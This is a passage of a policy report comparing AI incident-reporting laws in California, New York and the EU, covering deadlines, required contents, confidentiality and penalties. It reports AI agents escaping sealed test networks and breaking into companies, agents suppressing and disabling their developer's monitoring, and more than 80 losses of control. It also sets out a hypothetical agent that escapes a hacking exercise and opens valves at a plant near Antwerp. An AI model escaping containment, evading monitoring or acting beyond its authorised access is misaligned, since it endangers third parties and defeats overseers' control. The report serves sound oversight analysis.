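The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law covering organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers, requires reports in stages. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Member states had to apply the directive from October 2024, though many were late in passing their own laws. Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, NIS2 reporting would replace some reporting under the AI Act. Latham & Watkins explains that providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights.

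If a frontier AI agent broke into a European hospital and seriously disrupted its network, the hospital would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours, but the agent's developer would have five days under the Code, even though it has the logs.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required software makers to send an early warning within 24 hours when someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, then a notification within 72 hours and, according to Taylor Wessing, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A similar attack on JFrog's package server might now require JFrog to report, but the regulation refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and a lawyer could argue that an AI agent looking for test answers is not one.

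Data protection law has the most developed rules on when a reporting clock starts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to report a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. An organisation that reports later must explain why. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, says that an organisation is "aware" when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first, but expects it to begin promptly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches, but the current rules apply until legislators agree to the change.

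New York's trigger is closest to that of the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CIRCIA requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying it. They don't have to report until a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

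A rule for European financial firms limits how long a slow investigation can delay a report. A bank must report a major IT incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and in any case within 24 hours of first becoming aware of it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a similar rule. If SB 53 required a developer to report within 15 days of classifying an event and no more than 30 days after its staff first noticed it, OpenAI would have had to report the events it observed in late May by late June, provided that it eventually classified them as an incident.

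Borrowing these deadlines calls for caution. A nuclear operator can report within hours because the rule lists specific events, and control room staff can tell at once whether the reactor has shut down. Nobody can decide in four hours whether a deceptive model has "materially increased catastrophic risk". A 48-hour deadline, one of the changes now under discussion, would have the same problem unless the definition changes. An engineer could, however, confirm within a few hours that an agent has reached the internet from a supposedly sealed network, so a short deadline would be much easier to meet if the law listed events like that.

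## What a report says, who receives it and who may read it

A developer can satisfy California's reporting law with a few sentences, but a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has to explain how the incident happened, what evidence connects its model to the harm and what it is doing in response. In California, New York and the EU, the public will probably see very little of what officials receive.

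### Four items in California and New York

SB 53 required Cal OES to set up a way for developers to report incidents, and it specifies what the reports must cover. The enacted text, which CounselStack reproduces, lists four items:

- the date of the critical safety incident
- the reasons it qualifies as one
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

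New York's list is the same, according to Morrison Foerster.

The reasons the incident qualifies are probably the most valuable item, because they commit the company to one of the four legal categories. If the company reports a deception, it has to explain why it thinks the deception increased catastrophic risk, and an official could learn more from that explanation than from the description of the incident. The item on internal use shows whether the incident started inside the company, where outsiders were unlikely to notice it.

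The developer does not have to name the model, identify the victims, give the cause, describe what it has done since or say when it discovered the incident. The 15 days run from discovery, so an official can't tell from the four items whether a report is late. A single date also suits an injury better than an episode like the attack on Hugging Face, which, by OpenAI's own account, lasted more than two months. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents".

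Cal OES could add questions to its form, because the statute requires the reporting mechanism to include the four items but does not limit it to them. Developers probably would not have to answer the extra questions, and Cal OES, unlike New York's DFS office, cannot settle this by rule. New York could therefore get much fuller reports than California, even though both started from the same list of required items.

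### Nine items in the Code of Practice

The European Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code of Practice, and providers can use the template to show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

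*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the nine items a provider must supply. The table groups them by subject and compares them with the state lists.

| Subject | California and New York | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One date | Start and end dates, or best estimates |
| Events | A short and plain statement | The chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly |
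| Harm | Only what is needed to explain why the incident qualifies | The harm, and the victim or affected group |
| Model | Whether internal use was involved | Which model was involved, and what evidence shows its part |
| Response | Nothing | What the provider has done or intends to do, and what it recommends that officials do |
| Cause | Nothing | A root cause analysis, covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed |
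| Earlier signs | Nothing | Patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses |

The provider's first report includes everything except the root cause analysis and the earlier patterns. The provider has to report only to the best of its knowledge, and it notes anything it does not know. The detail should match the severity of the incident. A provider may combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one, which would help a company with hundreds of agents doing the same thing at once.

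act legal points out that the template has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last. An official following a long incident would have to work that out from the dates.

Signatories must also keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later, so the AI Office can ask for the evidence long after reading the report. SB 53's provisions on incident reports set no retention period. Article 55 requires companies to report only "relevant information" and possible corrective measures, so a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has more room to argue about what is relevant.

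### One incident, two reports

Take the invented chemical plant again, where an AI agent tampered with the valves and a worker suffered serious burns. Suppose that the plant is near Antwerp, in Belgium, and that the agent ran on a new version of a model the developer already sells in Europe. A minimal report to Cal OES could read:

> The incident occurred on 10 March. It is reportable because loss of control of a frontier model resulted in bodily injury. During a test, an AI agent sent commands to equipment at another company's site, and one person suffered burns. The incident involved internal use of the model.

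All of this is true and covers the four items. An official who read it would know that something serious had happened in a test, but not which country the plant was in, how the agent got out or whether it could still reach the valves. The official could call the company, but SB 53's provisions on incident reports give Cal OES no express power to demand answers.

The first report to the AI Office, if the company filled it in properly, would contain something like this:

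- Dates: from about 2 March, when the agent first left the test network, to 10 March.
- Harm: serious burns to one worker at a plant near Antwerp.
- Chain of events: the agent was taking part in a hacking exercise. It reached the internet through a misconfigured server, found a password for the plant's remote maintenance system and opened two valves.
- Model: a new version of the company's main commercial model, running without its usual safeguards.
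- Evidence: the agent's transcript and the company's network logs, which match the times in the plant's public statement.
- Response: the company stopped all similar tests on 24 March, blocked the agent's access and is searching the records of other tests.
- Recommendation: the Belgian authorities should warn other sites that use the same maintenance system.

The final report would also explain why the company's monitoring raised no alarm. It might mention eleven earlier tests in which agents reached the internet and did no harm.

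The comparison makes the European system look a little better than it is, because a company that has known about an incident for five days can honestly write "under investigation" next to the chain of events. But a signatory has to fill the gaps in later reports, whereas in California an amended report is optional. A developer can send Cal OES a copy of its European report, and one that has already written it might find that easier than writing a separate version, though its lawyers might prefer to send the four-line California report.

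### Who receives the reports

**Cal OES.** The office coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. Its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places the reporting portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for responding to cyberattacks. In August 2026 Governor Newsom gave the centre a new programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in networks and respond to attacks, according to SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026). The programme could bring in people who understand AI-driven hacking, but it also adds to the centre's work.

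The centre has had a specialist in frontier AI since June 2026, five months after the reporting duty began. The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises the state, placed Michael Chen at Cal OES as the office's first AI science adviser (CCST, 2026). Chen previously worked at METR, one of the two organisations that later investigated the Hugging Face attack. There he helped with outside evaluations of developers' models and contributed to a catalogue of cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Before joining Cal OES, he also co-wrote *Trust but Verify*.

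But he is one person, and his post also covers cyber defence, response plans and the risks of models that companies use internally. The council employs him, not the state, and he reports to the centre's commander, Matthew Sage. He is also a part-time doctoral student at Oxford. There is little public information on how many of his colleagues could understand an AI agent's transcript. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters before the law took effect that its effectiveness would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies enforcing it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, similarly recommends that both Cal OES and the Attorney General have access to specialised expertise.

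**The DFS office.** New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks and insurers and has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017. It therefore has long experience with urgent incident reports, but not with frontier models. Large developers fund its new office, which should make it easier to hire specialists than if the office had to compete for money in the state budget. The office has no record to judge yet, because its first incident reports can't be due before January 2027.

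The EU's AI Office is by far the largest of the specialised bodies that receive incident reports. It had more than 100 staff in 2025, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists, though only some of them work on the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to systemic risks. Perhaps more important, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also send the office their safety frameworks and a safety report on each covered model, so its staff can check whether a safeguard that failed is one the company had relied on.

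Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to inform national authorities "as appropriate". *Recital 115*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions reports to the Commission and national authorities without that qualification, but the operative article prevails. The company therefore makes the first judgement about whether to tell Belgium's authorities about the plant. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline.

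Both state laws let the developer choose the "appropriate" authority for an urgent disclosure under the 24-hour rule. This is sensible, because the people who can evacuate a factory are usually local. In the Antwerp case, the right authority would be the Belgian emergency services. But the developer may reach a duty officer who does not know what a frontier model is, and the laws do not specify what it has to tell that person, since the four required items apply only to ordinary reports. Neither law requires the police to pass the information to Cal OES or the DFS office.

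### Other ways officials can learn of an incident

Anyone can report an incident through California's portal, and New York must provide a channel for the public too. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public. Outsiders will often struggle to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. When Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been broken into, it could have described the intrusion to Cal OES in detail, but it did not know that the agents involved were OpenAI's.

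**Summaries of internal risk.** Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. New York will require them too. Officials could learn from the summaries about dangers that never become critical safety incidents. For example, if a company's agents had been defeating its monitoring, an honest assessment would have to address that even if no one was hurt.

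However, the duty covers assessments rather than events. A company that has assessed nothing in a quarter has nothing to summarize, and a company that has made assessments can leave out individual events. The information may also take a quarter or longer to arrive. Chen said when he was appointed that he looked forward to working with developers on reviewing these assessments, which suggests that Cal OES regards them as more than a formality.

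SB 53 protects employees in risk roles who warn the Attorney General or a federal authority about catastrophic risk. LawAI finds it unusual that these warnings do not go to Cal OES, which receives the companies' reports. The Attorney General may pass them on to other state agencies, so they could still reach Cal OES. Employees in any role can report a suspected breach of the law, including a company's failure to report an incident, to any government agency.

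Large frontier developers must also let staff in risk roles raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give whoever raised the concern monthly updates and tell its directors about these disclosures quarterly. LawAI expects that companies could often identify the person, especially if only a small group may use the channel, and the law does not expressly forbid them to try. The protections do not cover contractors or outside firms that evaluate models. These are serious omissions, since the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in tests run by an outside firm.

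The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's general whistleblower law still protects employees. LawAI notes that this law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects people who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. It also has no threshold of 50 casualties.

Since August 2026, an EU whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened a confidential online channel for such reports in November 2025. Employees everywhere have to recognise a breach before they can report it, and the definitions make that hard even for lawyers.

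### Who may read the reports

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, the law that lets the public request official documents. The exemption also covers summaries of internal risk and warnings from employees. Among incident reports, it covers only those "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so it does not cover a 24-hour disclosure to the police. However, police can usually withhold investigation records on other grounds.

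A separate provision limits access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to personnel with a specific need to know. It appears beside the rules on quarterly summaries, so it may apply only to those. Read literally, it would also cover an incident report in which the developer answered yes to the question about internal use. The tightest restrictions would then apply to reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which outsiders are least likely to learn about any other way.

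Cal OES and the Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but they don't have to. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters notes that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed, and that companies commonly use the trade secret label to avoid sharing information about their models. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as the governor emphasised in announcing his September order (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026), so federal officials may learn of a reported incident only if California or the company decides to tell them.

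In New York, reports are also exempt from public disclosure, and the DFS office may share them with other government bodies at its discretion. Neither state's list of recipients includes the victims or other AI developers, so these laws would give the operator of the Antwerp plant no right to learn that an AI agent had opened its valves.

**Annual reports.** The first public report from California's system is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in California Agency Reports, the state's register of required reports. Each year, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce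 a similar report on employees' warnings. New York's annual reports begin on 1 January 2028.

Anonymising so few companies is difficult. In January 2026 LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Others now accept that they are covered, but there are still so few that even a little detail about an incident would often identify the company. If Cal OES removes that detail, readers will learn little more than that one loss of control occurred. Cal OES also considers the Hugging Face attack unreportable, so its first report to the Legislature could list no incidents for the year in which AI agents broke into several real companies.

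Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and Article 55 applies this requirement to everything providers submit under it. EU officials also have a general duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, which continues after they leave their jobs. Under the Act, confidentiality does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so the AI Office could alert hospitals or factories to a danger without publishing the report that revealed it.

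Members of the public can request the Commission's documents under a separate law on access. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, public security or an investigation. For commercial interests and investigations, it must still disclose if there is an overriding public interest. California's exemption for incident reports has no such test. However, Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish an annual report on the incidents it hears about. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident, but it did not publish the report. Cal OES has disclosed less than that about its own portal.

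### What secrecy buys

The argument for secrecy is that the developer knows far more than anyone else about what its model did, and its lawyers would cut the report down to the legal minimum if a journalist, a competitor or a victim's lawyer could obtain it. Some details are also dangerous to publish, such as a method that still gets past a model's safeguards. A confidential channel should let engineers describe embarrassing mistakes to officials, who can then learn from them.

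The best-known example of confidential reporting is in aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent NASA accounts of mistakes and near misses since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The system receives many thousands of reports a year, and few people doubt that confidentiality is one reason.

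California's arrangement differs in ways that weaken the comparison. NASA is not the regulator, whereas Cal OES may share a developer's report with other state agencies, and the Attorney General can seek penalties. Keeping reports from the press will not make a company candid if it fears the state. The exemption from records requests also does not stop a plaintiff from asking a court to order the developer to produce its own copy. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, bars the use of a report as evidence in court, but SB 53's reporting provisions have no such protection. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

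California also requires very little information in the reports it keeps confidential. The four lines about the chemical plant contain no trade secret and nothing that would help an attacker. If the state wants candour, a long confidential report makes sense, and so does a short public one, but the legal minimum is a short confidential report.

NASA's system is also much more open about the content of its reports. It publishes the accounts in a searchable database, with names removed, so airlines can learn from each other's near misses. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the 2025 report by the expert panel behind SB 53 suggested that the state could set up a similar public registry of AI incidents, like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Only the annual report remains of that idea, and its statistics are a poor substitute for accounts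 of what went wrong.

### What secrecy hides

Other developers have the most practical reason to object to confidential reports. Anthropic found its own three intrusions by searching its records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, and Cal OES had kept the report confidential, Anthropic might have had no reason to look. A summary in January would have come five months later and might not have mentioned that the agents escaped from a test.

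Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed a private agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute says details of how the companies use the agreement are unclear, and it found no public sign that xAI systematically shares incident data with its rivals. The agreement also leaves out the smaller companies that build on these models and the people whose systems the models might attack.

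Secrecy also makes it harder to judge officials' decisions. Outsiders could question Cal OES's conclusion about the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI had published its own account and let METR and Redwood examine its records. If the evidence had been only in a confidential report, outsiders could not have noticed the office's mistake, if it was one. The Legislature could ask to see such a report, but only if it knew the report existed.

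Relying on companies to fill the gap voluntarily would be a mistake. CalMatters cites a Stanford group that studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents. The disclosures of 2026 were unusually full, but Hugging Face, the victim, had already made the break-in public. A company is under less pressure to explain itself when its victim hasn't noticed anything.

The strongest reasons for secrecy also expire. A flaw that would help attackers in July may be harmless by October, once the developer and its suppliers have fixed it. Security researchers routinely withhold details of a software flaw for about 90 days for this reason, but SB 53 sets no point at which a report loses its protection. Cal OES could publish an account of an old incident on its own initiative, since the exemption lets it refuse requests without clearly forbidding it to publish. But it would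 hesitate to do so, because the portal's page tells developers that they can submit reports confidentially, and Cal OES depends on their goodwill for anything beyond the four items a report must contain.

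## Penalties and the detection of unreported incidents

California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for hiding a critical safety incident. New York's limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But officials can seek a fine only if they find out about the incident, and in California and New York they depend mostly on the company to tell them.

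### Who can fine whom

Under SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, a large frontier developer can be penalized if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement the law prohibits, or breaks its own safety framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only by suing, so Cal OES cannot fine a company for a late report.

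New York's Attorney General will enforce the RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster, the March 2026 amendment cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and the fine for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Some summaries still give the maximum as $30 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file disclosures, presumably the statements that large developers must file with the DFS office.

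Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission imposes the fine itself, and the provider can challenge it in the EU's courts. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and what the provider promised under the Code of Practice, so signing the Code might reduce a fine.

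Small frontier developers must report incidents but face no penalty under either state's act. California's Attorney General might still be able to sue a small developer under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful" business practice. California courts have long let plaintiffs use that law to enforce other statutes, including some that have no penalty of their own. A court could then impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The developer could fairly reply that the legislature chose to exempt it from penalties.

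The European rules are potentially much harsher on small companies. For any provider with annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million rather than 3% of turnover, so a provider with a turnover of €30 million could in principle be fined half of it. Such a fine is unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

### What $1 million means to a large developer

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million, the limit on penalties under SB 53, about every 13 minutes. New York's $3 million would cost it less than 40 minutes' revenue. The European maximum would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the limit at $10 million, a little over two hours' revenue, before lawmakers reduced it to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

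The $40 billion must be turnover that the company booked in the previous financial year, because the European fine is based on that figure. AI companies often announce a "run rate" instead, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is higher than the previous year's turnover, so using it overstates the maximum fine. If a company's monthly revenue rose steadily from $1 billion in January to $3.3 billion in December, its run rate in December would be about $40 billion, but it would have booked only about $26 billion over the year, and the maximum fine would be about $780 million.

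Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the largest as of 2025, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's turnover the year before.

Penalties can add up across violations. OpenAI told the California Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those episodes had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, California could seek at most $80 million. New York's maximum would be $238 million if its law had been in force and its higher limit for later violations applied to every violation after the first. Most of the episodes probably did not meet the definition of a reportable incident, so penalties this large are unlikely.

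SB 53 does not specify whether a report that is 100 days late is one violation or 100. One is the more natural reading. Under that reading, a company already faces the full $1 million penalty once the 15 days have passed, so it gains little from reporting late, except that a judge may treat a short delay as less severe. A federal bill from July 2026 would avoid this problem by setting a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month's delay could cost $30 million (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

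### Why a company might report anyway

A company that fears exposure has stronger reasons to report an incident than the fine. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions one, the loss of goodwill among AI users. Hospitals and banks that buy AI services are probably harder to win back than individual users, and their contracts may let them leave. But the risk of losing customers encourages reporting only to the extent that unreported incidents are likely to be detected, because customers don't leave over incidents they never hear about.

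Companies that conceal incidents can face large penalties if the concealment is discovered, as Uber did after a 2016 data breach. Hackers stole data on about 57 million of its users and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 and told neither the victims nor the authorities. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later, and in 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with the attorneys general of every state. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. That conviction depended on the Federal Trade Commission already investigating Uber's security at the time of the breach, so not every executive who conceals an incident could be convicted on the same grounds. SB 53 has no criminal penalty for failing to report.

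**False statements.** SB 53 separately prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Failing to file a report does not break this rule, because it is not a statement. But large developers publish a great deal about safety, and one that praised its monitoring after a model had secretly defeated it could violate the rule. The rule exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not exempt.

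This rule has the same $1 million limit, again only for large developers. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits misleading business practices. Its limit is $2,500 per violation, but the total could be higher because courts may count every misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A safety claim on a website with millions of visitors might produce a similar total if a court accepted that way of counting.

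### How a hidden incident would come to light

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August 2026 hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. If Cal OES has received no reports, there may have been no reportable incidents, or companies may have missed them or decided not to report them.

Victims can expose some incidents, but they often can't tell who is responsible. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in, and Services Australia didn't notice its intruder. Some of the most important incidents have no outside victim, such as when a model deceives its developer's monitoring and an engineer catches it weeks later.

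Journalists have found at least one incident that the developer had not disclosed. Mission Local credits Reuters with linking OpenAI to the agents that took over a German website in May. The link was easier to find because the agents wrote on a public site and identified themselves as OpenAI's. A reporter would have had far less evidence if the agents had exchanged messages on a private server.

Employees are the best placed to know about unreported incidents, and many are willing to speak publicly about risk. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking for slower development. Giving officials internal records of a particular incident is a much bigger step, because the employee may be one of the few people who knew about it.

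Outside investigators, such as METR and Redwood Research after the July attack, see only what the company shows them. An auditor with a legal right of access could compare a company's internal security tickets with the reports it had sent to the state. Lawmakers cut yearly audits from SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, those audits would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocols, so they might have found an unreported incident only indirectly, and perhaps a year late.

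Some incidents go unreported because the company itself doesn't know about them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Penalties can't make a developer in that position report incidents that its systems never recorded.

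The October disclosure also closely matches SB 53's deception category. The agents interfered with OpenAI's monitoring, and because they were in internal use, the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception would not obviously apply. OpenAI could still argue that switching off an alert is not a "deceptive technique", or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI sent one to Cal OES.

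### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The earliest public test of SB 53 concerned a safety framework, not an incident report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards against models that deceive their developers or sabotage safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them.

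*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release.

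A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office could not confirm or deny any investigation. A dispute over an unreported incident would probably be similar to this one. In both, the company writes the standard, or interprets a vague one, and then judges its own compliance using evidence that outsiders don't have.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

To prepare for more of this work, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office planned in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he said in September his office was also examining Anthropic. Pennsylvania's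 attorney general joined a coalition that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says Bonta served an investigative subpoena in September, while *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) says October. Both may be right, since the state's complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural.

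On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. It does not cite SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and that its unsafe experiments endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

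Bonta had good reasons to rely on the older laws. Cal OES had already said publicly that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and although the Attorney General can disagree, OpenAI would quote that statement in its defence. SB 53's penalty section also provides only for monetary penalties, whereas the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. He is also asking the court to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

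He seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. At that rate, 400 violations by one entity would equal the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it base claims on breaches of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would also breach SB 53 if those policies include its published framework.

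The reporting system had not revealed the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI disclosed in its answers to the Attorney General. Officials learned the number only after a public scandal and a formal investigation. IBTimes UK cautions that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint's introduction does not explain how OpenAI defined losing control, and some cases may have been trivial.

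According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to a subpoena with only publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has not yet had to answer the complaint in court, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, which suggests that it expects to learn more from other people than from the company.

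States are also using consumer protection law against harms that will almost never count as critical safety incidents. By the time California sued, at least eight other states had cases against OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

### Information requests from Brussels

The European Commission has a stronger tool than Cal OES for finding unreported incidents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over the incident documentation that providers must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request states the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Those fines have the same 3% limit as the fine for not reporting. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model and examine it.

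These powers would suit a case such as RubyGems, where the Commission knew of an incident but had received no formal report. The Commission could ask OpenAI for every similar incident, and the company would risk far more by sending it a "smattering" of documents than by missing a deadline in California. But the Commission needs some reason to ask, and it must frame the request around the Act's duties. A provider could refuse to describe an experiment with an unreleased model, arguing that the Act does not apply to it.

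### If a federal rule takes over

SB 53 lets developers meet California's reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Cal OES designates by regulation. The federal standard must have incident reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that wants to use this option must declare its intention to Cal OES. California then treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard also violates SB 53. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must cancel the designation if the federal standard is no longer equivalent.

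Because guidance documents qualify, a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable in California against any company that chose to follow it. However, the federal standard doesn't have to require companies to send reports to California. If every developer switched to it, Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from developers and would depend on a federal office to share them.

Cal OES might designate a law like the bill described by Trahan's office. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary and let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports. California could therefore keep its access only if Attorney General Bonta opted in. The bill would also require very large developers to hire licensed outside bodies to assess their safety measures continuously, which would give outsiders a regular chance to notice unreported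 incidents.

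## Whether a report would help officials while a crisis unfolds

Supporters of incident reporting sometimes describe it as an alarm: an AI agent attacks a hospital, the developer tells the government, and officials limit the damage. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. The developer notices the event.
2. The developer recognises that it has to report the event.
3. The report arrives while officials can still reduce the harm.
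4. The report contains enough for them to act on.
5. The officials who receive it understand it and have the power to act.

If each of the five conditions held four times in five, independently of the others, a report would help in only about a third of crises (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conditions aren't independent, because a company with good monitoring will tend to notice a crisis sooner and also have more to report. But a law that fixes one condition, such as the deadline, can still make little difference because the others may fail.

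### Noticing the event and recognising it

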